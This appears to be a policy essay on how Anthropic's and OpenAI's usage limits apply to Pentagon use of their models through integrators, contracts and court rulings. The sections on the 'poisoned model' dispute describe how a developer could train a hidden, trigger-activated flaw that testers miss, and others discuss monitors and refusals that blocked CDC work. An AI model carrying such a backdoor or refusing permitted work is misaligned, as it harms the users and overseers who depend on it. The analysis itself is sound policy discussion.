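Suppose an integrator promises Anthropic that it "will not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans". The integrator then sells its software to a military office without mentioning the ban. If an analyst in that office uses Claude to track thousands of Americans, the analyst has broken no promise to Anthropic. The integrator could argue that it hasn't either, since it did no surveillance itself. Anthropic could prevent this by requiring the integrator to put the same ban in its customer contracts.

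Even then, the wording of Anthropic's ban could change in the integrator's contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon's lawyers might accept a ban on "unlawful mass surveillance", and the integrator might think this close enough to the original. But suppose the office buys phone location data on millions of people from a commercial broker and asks Claude to find patterns in it. If the purchase and the analysis are legal, the reworded ban does not cover them, although Anthropic's original ban might. The example is realistic. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote in a letter to the Pentagon that it regularly acquires huge commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data (Warren (2026)).

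A prime contract could also include Anthropic's exact words and still override them. Government contracts often have an order-of-precedence clause, which sets which document prevails if two conflict. If the contract gives the government a license for any lawful use and ranks that license above the supplier's terms, the ban has no effect. The integrator would then have made incompatible promises to Anthropic and the government. Anthropic could accuse the integrator of breaking their agreement or stop supplying new models, but it would have no claim against the Pentagon.

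Even a binding ban on surveillance is hard to enforce in time. Tillipman (2026) points out in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that under an ordinary federal contract, a supplier that disagrees with the government usually has to keep working and seek compensation later. The surveillance could end months or years before anyone rules on it. Under an other transaction agreement, the supplier has only the dispute procedures it negotiated. If the model came through an integrator, normally only the integrator can bring a claim against the government, which is probably one of its best customers.

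As a last resort, the developer can end the agreement, but this cannot undo past uses and may not prevent the next one. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until it had a replacement.

### Did Anthropic's bans reach the Pentagon?

In a Pentagon memorandum of March 2, 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations. He wrote that the terms of service in Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor" clearly permitted this use, but he did not name the contractor.

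The agreement Michael described was between Anthropic and the contractor. The Pentagon had not signed it, but he cited its terms to defend the Pentagon's conduct. This suggests that officials treated Anthropic's rules as relevant to what they could do with Claude, at least when those rules supported their position.

The Pentagon may have been following Anthropic's rules when only its contractor had a duty to, so its compliance doesn't prove that the rules legally bound it. They would have bound the Pentagon only if the prime contract included them or referred to them. The District Court called Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit", but it did not have to decide who could enforce the policy against whom, because the lawsuit was about how the government punished Anthropic.

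### The four agreements of July 2025

In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements directly with AI developers, but most military use of their models still went through intermediaries. On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* reports that OpenAI had already received a similar award in June. The companies were to compete for individual task orders, so the ceiling did not guarantee them any particular income.

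The money was for developing AI agents for military tasks. The same announcement directed users to intermediaries for everyday access to models. Combatant commands and headquarters staff could use an Army service built on software from the company Ask Sage. Others could use models inside the Pentagon's data platforms, including Maven.

The terms of the direct agreements stayed secret for more than a year. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act with help from the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and obtained more than 400 pages. According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the pages include the original paperwork for all four companies and later amendments. Each company agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making".

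All four agreements also provide for an exchange of information. The Pentagon may give the developers test data, briefings on military missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the developers comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy, explain how well their models perform and predict what future models will be able to do. Their engineers and policy experts also forecast the risks of their own products and take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

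These provisions give a developer a way to learn how the military wants to use AI, which a subcontract with an integrator might not provide. But a developer briefed on a planned mission may still not know what users asked the model.

Critics raised other objections to the arrangement. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products. Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at Cambridge, said that such close cooperation casts some doubt on the limits developers say they have placed on the Pentagon. Her point is reasonable, but the released pages don't show whether the limits hold, because a developer can work closely with the military on hundreds of tasks and still have a binding ban on two others.

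Many of the pages are heavily redacted. The Pentagon expanded the projects over time, and the government blacked out descriptions of the added work, citing military secrecy and the companies' confidentiality. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 27, 2026 amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it had received about Google or xAI, but it was still waiting for those companies' agreements on classified networks, so their final terms may include one.

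The Pentagon and OpenAI later said that the documents that included a request for "minimal refusal rates" were drafts the government had released by mistake, and that the final contract had no such provision. If so, the documents are evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but not of what OpenAI agreed to.

### "Any lawful use" in every contract

In an AI strategy issued on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, or until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract "through which AI services are procured" (Department of War, 2026). He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

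The instruction is broad enough to cover intermediaries. A contract for an integrator's software is a contract for AI services if the software includes a language model, even if no developer signs it. The integrator must then offer the Pentagon any lawful use of another company's model, which it can do safely only if the developer has given it equally broad rights. Integrators therefore have good reason to choose models whose terms grant those rights, and this puts pressure on developers that have no contract with the Pentagon.

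Tillipman thinks Hegseth's sentence about usage policies can apply to technology as well as contracts. A model trained to decline certain requests, or a safety classifier that blocks them, also limits lawful military applications. On this reading, a developer could accept the new clause and still fall short of what Hegseth wants if its model refuses a lawful order. The Pentagon did not publish the clause with the strategy, as LexBlog noted, so the strategy alone does not show whether the clause covers refusals.

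The Pentagon had made a similar demand of Anthropic before Hegseth issued his strategy. The District Court found that in autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to accept a provision letting the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses".

The reference to contractors and subcontractors matters because an integrator has its own agreement with Anthropic. If Anthropic had lifted its ban on mass surveillance only for the Pentagon, that agreement would still have bound the integrator, which could have declined to build a surveillance tool on Claude even if the Pentagon ordered one. If the permission also covers integrators, the integrator no longer has that reason to refuse.

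Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its two bans. The Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. The District Court ruled against that designation in August, but in September a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's related challenge under a different law, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

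### The eight agreements of May 2026

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. It said the companies would put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". SpaceX now includes xAI, and Reflection, an AI startup, had not yet released a model to the public.

If an OpenAI model runs in Amazon's classified cloud, the Pentagon has an agreement with both companies. That probably makes it harder for either company to object that its standard terms forbid a lawful use. Palantir, Scale AI and Anduril are not among the eight companies with these agreements. A model inside one of their products still depends on at least two other agreements, one between the developer and the integrator and one between the integrator and the Pentagon.

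Very little else is public. Oracle's own announcement (2026) used the phrase "for lawful use", without the word "operational". This may only be a difference in wording between two press releases. "Lawful operational use" could also summarize longer clauses that differ by company, as the separate oversight section in OpenAI's amendment suggests.

Warren wrote to Hegseth on July 6 to find out. She said the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts beyond that phrase, despite earlier requests. She asked for the full text of all eight. She also asked whether their terms were identical and whether any company had received narrower language that the Pentagon had refused to give Anthropic. The answer to that last question would show whether the Pentagon objected to limits in general or to the ones Anthropic proposed.

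### The proposed standard terms for the whole government

The General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, tried to go further than the Pentagon. On March 6, 2026, it published a draft clause for companies that sell AI through its contracts, including the Multiple Award Schedule. The Schedule is a catalog of pre-negotiated deals that any federal agency can order from, including military ones. If a deal includes a developer's usage policy, the agencies that order from it generally cannot override the policy. A standard clause would let GSA override such policies for all of them.

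The draft would have given the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026), this license would have applied regardless of the terms of the developer's commercial license. The government could also have connected the AI system to its own systems. Tillipman reported that another provision would have prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce answers or analyses because of the supplier's "discretionary policies".

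The draft's order-of-precedence provision put GSA's clause above any conflicting commercial terms, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*. The draft would also have made the seller responsible for ensuring that its AI supplier complied. The law firm gave the example of a company with 200 employees that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company gets its model from a large developer by clicking "accept" on standard terms it has no power to negotiate. Under the draft, it would have had to certify that the developer met every requirement of a government clause the developer had never signed.

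The Pentagon's integrators face the same problem, but Palantir or Microsoft, unlike the small company, can bargain with a developer. The small company would have had to find a more accommodating developer, stop selling to the government, or make a promise it could not be sure of keeping.

After companies objected, GSA published a revised clause on June 17 that concentrates on protecting government data that large language models process. The new version pulls back from the license for any lawful purpose, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also requires the government to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause. According to PilieroMazza, another law firm, the clause applies only to GSA contracts under which a language model will process government data. The clause was still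 a proposal on July 20, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

GSA's retreat did not affect Hegseth's instruction, which covers the Pentagon's own contracts. The retreat does show that suppliers can get a standard term changed when they object publicly and together. The Pentagon negotiated with each developer separately, and when Anthropic refused, the department had other developers to turn to.

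### Why the government wants uniform terms

The administration's main argument is that elected leaders and the officers under them should make military decisions, because they answer to the public for how the military fights and a company's executives do not. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders in February that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, makes the same argument, describing an unbroken chain of accountability from the democratic process through civilian leaders to the troops.

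The government also wants to be sure that its AI tools will keep working in a war, since commanders may plan operations around them. Trump ordered national security agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or change it significantly without the government's approval.

A third reason is that the administration wants to be able to change suppliers easily. In his memorandum, Trump blames earlier administrations for creating "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". Hegseth wants new models available to the military within 30 days of their public release. He also told program managers to insist on open interfaces, so that another company can connect its product without the prime contractor's help. Uniform terms would make such changes simpler, because an office that replaced one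 model with another would not have to check again which of its tasks were allowed.

Tillipman writes that contractors restrict how the government uses their products all the time and that the law on commercial purchases expects it, so she does not accept that limits on the government are illegitimate. She worries more that "any lawful use" leaves the government to interpret the limits on its own conduct, and she thinks Congress and the courts should set rules for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Warren adds that existing law has large gaps, since no statute forbids the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The government can answer that the military remains subject to the Constitution and to its own policies whatever a contract says. Trump's memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance, but the president can change it without asking Congress or any supplier.

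Anthropic's case rested partly on how well Claude would perform a task, which is a separate question from whether the task is legal. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how Claude behaves and fails, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's operations. The Pentagon could reply that it tests every model itself before using it. Whether a contract should include such a limit then depends on who knows more about the model's failures in combat. Each side has information the other lacks, since the developer knows how it trained the model and the military knows what it is using the model for.

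The desire for dependable tools is a weaker reason to override usage policies. A developer could interrupt a model during an operation only if it had access to the model, and the District Court found that Anthropic had no access to Claude once it was on the Pentagon's systems. Interruption is a more realistic concern when the model runs in a cloud that the developer or its partner controls, but the government could then ask for a promise of uninterrupted service, which would not require the developer to permit every lawful use.

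Trump's memorandum also lets the government put pressure on developers it has no contract with. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year. An integrator could therefore have to drop a developer because of the developer's other dealings with the government, even if the developer had kept every promise in its agreement with the integrator.

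## Who can change a deployed model, and who can see what it does?

Once Claude runs on a classified Pentagon network, Anthropic has no direct way to find out whether someone has broken a contract term, and it can't act on a breach it doesn't know about. It can still influence Claude there in two ways, by training the model before delivery and by deciding whether to supply another version.

Most of the evidence comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic had an interest in showing that it could not interfere with Claude, because the Pentagon had given that possibility as one reason for designating the company a supply-chain risk. This designation is a legal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August 2026 that the government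 had not rebutted Ramasamy's evidence. The government itself relied on his description of how the Pentagon tests models.

### Seven settings in three kinds of deployment

A model's behavior depends on its training and on its configuration, the settings that other people choose when they deploy it. The table shows who can change each setting and who can see it in three cases.

| Setting | Developer's commercial service | Claude hosted on a classified Pentagon network | Downloaded open-weight model |
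|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer controls it. Customers see only how the model behaves. | Anthropic controls it until delivery. The Pentagon can test the result. | Anyone with a copy can retrain it. The developer cannot see the changes. |
| Version | The developer adds and retires versions. Both sides know which one is running. | Anthropic supplies a version, and the Pentagon approves it and knows when it is running. | The user chooses. The developer does not know which copies are in use. |
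| System prompt | The customer usually writes it. The developer can see it. | The integrator or a military office probably writes it. Anthropic cannot see it. | The user writes it, and the developer cannot see it. |
| Safety classifiers | The developer runs them and sees the results. | A monitor records risk scores. Anthropic can neither operate it nor read the scores. | The user decides whether to have any. |
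| Connected tools | The customer chooses them. The developer can see the model's requests to them. | The integrator or a military office probably chooses them. Anthropic cannot see their use. | The user chooses them, and the developer cannot see their use. |
| Logs | The developer and the customer can both keep them. | The integrator and the Pentagon can keep them. Anthropic cannot read them. | Only the user can keep them. |
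| Shutdown | The developer can close the account. | The Pentagon or the host can stop the model. Anthropic cannot. | Only whoever runs the copy can stop it. |

In the commercial column, "can see" means the information passes through the developer's computers, but some customers negotiate privacy terms that limit what the developer may keep or read.

The two entries marked "probably" are inferences from Palantir's general product, in which whoever builds an assistant makes these choices. Anthropic almost certainly cannot view the Pentagon's system prompts, because they are sent to the model along with users' requests, which Anthropic cannot view.

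New tools can change what a model does without any change to its weights. If an integrator first lets Claude search a library of intelligence reports and later also lets it request surveillance flights, its mistakes can now send an aircraft to the wrong place. The District Court noted that the risk of unintended behavior is higher when a model acts with little human supervision. Anthropic would not learn about the new tool unless the integrator or the Pentagon mentioned it.

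An open-weight model differs from Claude mainly in that the customer can retrain it. EdgeRunner could retrain OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it liked, whereas the Pentagon receives Claude with its training finished. An integrator that wants Claude to refuse less has to ask Anthropic for a different model or try to reduce refusals through the system prompt.

### How Claude Gov differs from commercial Claude

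Commercial Claude's three layers of protection are its training, its real-time safeguards and its usage policy. Claude Gov, which the Pentagon has used through Anthropic's partners since March 2025, has a different version of each.

Anthropic trained Claude Gov to work with classified material. Standard Claude may refuse to handle such documents, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the appeals court in Washington. Intelligence analysts routinely work with secret reports, but an ordinary user who pastes one in may have leaked or stolen it.

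Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, so it cannot block a prompt or change an answer. The scores might help someone on the network notice misuse, but the District Court did not say who, if anyone, reads them. After deployment Anthropic has no access to "any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems", according to its brief. (A probe is a tool that looks for signs of particular behavior in a model's internal calculations.)

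The usage policy is only a contract term, so nothing in the software checks whether a request breaks Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Claude might still refuse some prohibited requests because of its training, but Anthropic could not know whether it had.

An incident in 2025 shows why government customers want a separate version. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, were using commercial Claude, and it refused some of their prompts. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work.

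The government's lawyers repeatedly cited this CDC incident as evidence against Anthropic. The incident shows that a developer's choices can block legitimate work at a federal agency. But the District Court found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved the problem. The CDC is also a civilian agency, and it was using a model that Anthropic had not adapted for government work, so the incident is weak evidence about Claude Gov.

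### How the Pentagon tests a model before using it

The cloud providers and the Pentagon check each new Claude model's security and behavior. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks, then compare its responses with human responses and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic's only role is to respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

Testers could, for example, have a new version of the model summarize 200 intelligence reports that experienced analysts have already summarized. If it consistently left out casualty figures that the analysts included, the testers would notice and could ask Anthropic about it. They could then reject the model or warn users about the omissions.

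The checks start again with each new model because it may behave differently on tasks unrelated to the problem it was meant to fix. A software company can often repair one function without changing the rest of the program, but to replace a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new one.

The Pentagon is in a strong position because nothing from Anthropic reaches its users without approval. Anthropic told the appeals court that the government can directly test any aspect of a model's behavior. Testers can indeed ask whatever they like, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the requests that users will eventually make. They may also have little time, because Hegseth has set a 30-day target for bringing in new models.

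Testers also have to retest a model when its configuration changes. If they approve Claude for summarizing documents, their results are weak evidence of how it will behave after an integrator connects it to a drone scheduling system. Anthropic could not check whether anyone had tested the combination.

### The Pentagon's three claims about control

In his memorandum of March 2, Emil Michael made three technical claims about Claude to justify Anthropic's designation. He said the model was a "black box" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also said that it could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that Anthropic could disable it or change its behavior during a military operation.

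The last of these became known as the "kill switch" dispute. If Michael was right, a commander might lose a system while troops depended on it. Michael repeated the claim in a sworn declaration on March 17, writing that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

Anthropic told the appeals court that it has "no back door or remote kill switch", that its staff cannot log into a Pentagon system to modify or disable a running model, and that it cannot send changes to the model without the Pentagon's knowledge. This fits what is known about air-gapped networks, which a shutdown command from outside could not reach.

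The Pentagon's position then changed. In a second declaration, dated March 24, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions of Claude and no longer said that Anthropic might shut it off during an operation. By the summer, the government's lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern" (the Department of War).

The District Court ruled that the record did not support the original claims. The Pentagon had not explained, even in general terms, how a backdoor would work or how Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. Judge Rita Lin treated the government's changing explanations as one sign that it had invented a justification after deciding to punish Anthropic.

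In the appeals court, however, Michael filed another declaration listing ways Anthropic could supposedly still affect its models after delivery. It mentioned Anthropic engineers with security clearances who might work on a deployed model. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could give them access, and that they would work for the Pentagon under its supervision.

That reply narrows Anthropic's claim. The company's staff may sometimes be able to reach a deployed model, and a dishonest engineer could then do some damage. But unlike with a switch at Anthropic's headquarters, the Pentagon decides who gets in and can watch what they do, as it does with any other contractor that repairs its equipment.

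Michael's claim about drift has a similar problem, because a deployed copy of Claude is static. Its weights do not change with use, and Anthropic cannot add new data to it. The District Court also noted that the record did not explain why the Pentagon's own tests would miss drift or hidden biases.

Answers can still get worse over time. A model trained in 2025 will lack information about an enemy missile introduced in 2026 unless someone gives it the relevant documents. An integrator might also make answers worse by changing the system prompt or connecting a faulty database. These problems would look like drift to an analyst, but the people who run the system would be better able than Anthropic to cause or fix them.

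Anthropic limited its statements to Claude's "existing arrangements" on classified systems. They do not apply to a model that the developer runs on its own computers and can switch off. They also do not describe every Pentagon agreement, since OpenAI reportedly negotiated its own "safety layer" in 2026.

### Could a developer sabotage the next version?

The Pentagon later stopped stressing the kill switch and argued mainly that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model. The government's lawyers wrote that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model" to match its own moral and policy views. The government worried that such undisclosed guardrails could endanger troops and civilians, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

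A flaw deliberately trained into a model is technically much more plausible than a remote shutdown. A developer could train a model to work normally on almost everything but give slightly worse advice about one kind of strike. Nobody can find such a flaw by reading the weights as a programmer reads code. Testers might miss it too, especially if it appeared only when a request contained an unusual combination of words. The developer would not need access to the network the model runs on, because the flaw would already be in the model when it was delivered.

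Anthropic answered that a real saboteur would have quietly accepted the Pentagon's terms and stayed in the supply chain. This is a good reason to doubt that Anthropic planned sabotage, but it does not show that the Pentagon would catch a company that did.

The District Court gave a stronger answer: the risk is not specific to Anthropic. Many suppliers of military software could hide something in an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the government's only remaining argument was its distrust of Anthropic as a company. The court found no basis for expecting Anthropic to sabotage its own product just because it had argued openly about a contract.

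The government's account also did not explain well why the contract mattered. Anthropic pointed out in its brief that the government had told the District Court it would not have acted against Anthropic if the company had agreed to allow every lawful use. But that agreement would not have made a poisoned model any easier to detect.

At a hearing in May, however, two of the three appeals court judges suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic could justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Those two judges formed the majority that ruled for the Pentagon in September.

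An appeals court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The court noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

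The two courts disagreed about what the law allows, but their descriptions of the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot access a classified network, but the refusals it trained into Claude still work there. A refusal is far less dangerous than sabotage because the user can see it and testers can look for it in advance. But a commander who urgently needs an answer may not care much about that difference, which is the best argument for treating built-in limits as a military risk.

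### What the developer can still influence

Training is the only technical way Anthropic can limit what people do with Claude on a classified network. Anthropic has said that in practice it can influence the model's operation for the Pentagon "only prior to operational deployment". A trained refusal works in every copy of the model without a connection to Anthropic.

Training is a poor way to enforce Anthropic's two bans, however, because the model has only the information it is sent. An analyst might ask Claude to match two tables of phone numbers and locations. If nothing in the request shows that the phones belong to Americans, Claude has no basis for identifying the task as domestic surveillance. The software might also split a large task into hundreds of small requests, each of which looks harmless. With autonomous weapons, the requests may not show whether a person will review a target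 before the weapon fires.

A model trained to refuse whenever it is unsure would also refuse much legitimate work. The Pentagon would probably notice this in testing and choose another supplier. Developers that want military customers therefore have a commercial reason to build in few refusals and put their limits on use in the contract instead.

Anthropic can also exert influence by declining to supply a new model if it believes that someone has misused the old one. The old copy would keep running, so a refusal would have little effect at first. Over the following months, it would put the Pentagon at a growing disadvantage as the old Claude fell behind improving rival models.

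A developer's threat to withhold future models is stronger when the military has no other supplier. When Maven relied on Claude alone, losing future versions would have been a real problem, but by February 2026 Hegseth could point to other suppliers. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defense, to make Anthropic provide Claude without its limits. If the government can compel a developer to deliver its next model, the developer cannot use that model as leverage.

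The two sides also disagreed about whether Anthropic wanted a say in individual operations. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. He called this an "approval role" in the chain of decisions. Anthropic denied ever asking for such a role and said it had offered contract language that ruled one out. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

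Even on Michael's account, Claude would have kept answering requests if Anthropic had said no on the phone call or had not picked up. The Pentagon could have used it anyway, and Anthropic might never have known. But officers who wanted to respect the contract would have had to wait for an answer, perhaps during an attack. The Pentagon had good reason to object to that delay, although it is a much smaller problem than a company being able to turn off the military's software.

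### Faults that the developer cannot see

The Pentagon wants to keep its requests to the model secret because they could reveal what it knows, what it plans to attack and which sources it relies on. But the secrecy has drawbacks for the Pentagon as well as for Anthropic, because it prevents the developer from seeing malfunctions as well as misuse.

In a commercial service, a developer can look for patterns across many customers. If a new version starts inventing citations or refusing ordinary medical questions, the developer may notice within days and change the model or its filters. On a classified network, Anthropic has to wait for someone to report the problem. A user must recognize the mistake and tell the right office, which must then decide what it can share without revealing secrets. A useful report often needs the exact request and answer, but sending them may be prohibited.

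Users easily notice a refusal, as the CDC's staff did, but they are less likely to notice when a summary leaves out the one report that contradicts the others. An analyst who trusts the summary has no reason to open the original documents, so the Pentagon's testers, let alone Anthropic, may never learn of the mistake.

Anthropic knows only what its customers choose to tell it about Claude's performance on classified tasks, which makes some of the company's evidence less reassuring. Ramasamy said that, apart from the argument over usage limits, the company had "only ever received positive feedback about Claude's performance" from government customers. Amodei told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed a military operation. Both statements may be accurate, but Claude could still have failed on many classified tasks without the company finding out.

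The lack of information also weakens Amodei's argument that Anthropic's bans are based on its knowledge of how Claude fails. The company can learn a lot from its own tests and commercial customers, but it cannot study how Claude performs with real military data, under time pressure and connected to software it has never seen. The Pentagon and its integrators have the logs to study those conditions, but without Anthropic's help they may struggle to work out why Claude failed or whether it will fail again.

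## Did OpenAI's 2026 agreement keep more control with the developer?

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks that appears to give it more control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude. OpenAI says it runs its own safeguards and has cleared staff working alongside the Pentagon. But the government has kept the contract's oversight section secret, and no public evidence shows that the safeguards cover OpenAI's models inside Maven.

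OpenAI's 2026 agreement expanded the prototype deal it had made directly with the Pentagon in 2025, so it is a good test of whether a developer can regain control by contracting directly instead of supplying an integrator.

### What OpenAI says it controls

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the company signed, is the fullest description of the agreement. The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as the computers inside drones. OpenAI operates what it calls a safety stack, the safeguards around a model, and keeps "full discretion" over it. The stack includes safety classifiers that OpenAI can run and update to check whether anyone is crossing its limits. OpenAI also says it gives the Pentagon only models that have had safety training.

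If OpenAI's description is accurate, the company could notice a forbidden use itself, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

Running in the cloud alone does not give a developer this control. Claude also ran in a cloud that Anthropic could not access. To install a new classifier on an air-gapped network, OpenAI would need cleared staff with access or the cloud provider's help. OpenAI does not explain in its statement how it does this.

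OpenAI's control over its safeguards may also conflict with President Trump's June order, which aims to keep companies from degrading military AI or significantly changing it without approval. If an updated OpenAI classifier began blocking requests that officers had been making for months, the Pentagon could call that degradation. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has applied the order to OpenAI's agreement.

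OpenAI says its cleared engineers will help the government and its cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". In discussions of weapons, that phrase often describes a person who approves each attack, but OpenAI's staff do not have that role. According to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees, "You do not get to make operational decisions". He said the Pentagon would listen to the company's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

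### How the limits compare with the contract

OpenAI announced three limits on the use of its models. The contract language it published is narrower.

| OpenAI's stated limit | Published contract language |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent directing of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
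| No high-stakes automated decisions | No high-stakes decisions for which the same rules require a human's approval |

Otherwise, the Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes". The ban on directing autonomous weapons depends on other rules, so it would cover less if the Pentagon stopped requiring human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this objection in a memo to his staff, writing that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth could change the policy on his own, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*.

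OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published language only partly supports this. A sentence about testing autonomous weapons before use gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on such weapons, January 25, 2023, but the clause on human control has no date. Perhaps an unpublished part of the contract specifies which version of the policy applies.

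OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, which the cloud-only rule prevents. This argument is good when applied to a missile or a drone that has lost contact, but weaker for a drone with a working data link, because a model in the cloud could send it orders until someone jammed the signal.

The surveillance clause changed within days. The original version banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that using AI to analyze lawfully purchased data could amount to mass surveillance. On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including by using purchased data.

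This addition would stop an office from buying phone location data to follow particular Americans. But if the office searched the same data for a foreign agent's contacts and collected the movements of 10,000 Americans in the process, it could say that it had not tracked them deliberately. Lawyers and OpenAI employees raised this problem with the wording, according to The Decoder.

Amodei's account of his negotiations suggests that the exact wording mattered to the Pentagon. He wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Depending on the rest of the sentence it appeared in, that phrase could have covered the search for the foreign agent's contacts, while OpenAI's might not.

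The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services under this contract. They would need a new agreement, according to OpenAI, or "a follow-on modification", according to a post by Altman quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI would presumably have to consent to either.

OpenAI says it can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. This threat could be more serious than Anthropic's, because OpenAI says it operates part of the system. But OpenAI would first have to detect the violation.

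### What the released contract shows

OpenAI did not respond when The Intercept (2026) asked for specific contract language in March. Months later, The Intercept obtained a redacted copy of the February 27 amendment through its lawsuit.

The copy confirms that OpenAI's engineers will help government employees install and use its models. They may work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. An engineer at Central Command could learn things about how the model is used that no one at Anthropic's headquarters could learn about Claude, such as whether officers read the reports behind a summary before they act on it.

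However, much of what the engineer learned would be classified, so they could not freely share it with OpenAI's managers. The engineer's job is also to make the system useful to the command. The safety researchers would be more likely to look for misuse, but the parts of the contract that The Intercept describes do not mention them.

The fully redacted "System Oversight" section probably explains who checks the system and how. It might give OpenAI the right to read requests, or let it see only totals, such as the number of requests a classifier flagged each week. Or it might concern the Pentagon's oversight and give OpenAI no rights.

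The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but those companies' agreements for classified networks were still missing, so this does not prove that OpenAI got better terms. Jeremy Lewin, a senior official for foreign assistance, said in February that xAI had accepted the same terms as OpenAI, including "certain mutually agreed upon safety mechanisms", according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. He also said that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise.

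Even an unredacted copy might not describe the final safeguards. When OpenAI announced that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, some of those guardrails did not yet exist. On March 4, OpenAI's national security policy lead, Connie LaRossa, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated", The Decoder reports. The two sides had given themselves three months to settle technical safety mechanisms and particular uses. Fortune had also described the technical enforcement as something OpenAI planned to build.

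### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Altman told staff that the government could not force a model to do something it refused to do, according to Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript*. This protection would have little effect if OpenAI supplied a model that almost never refused.

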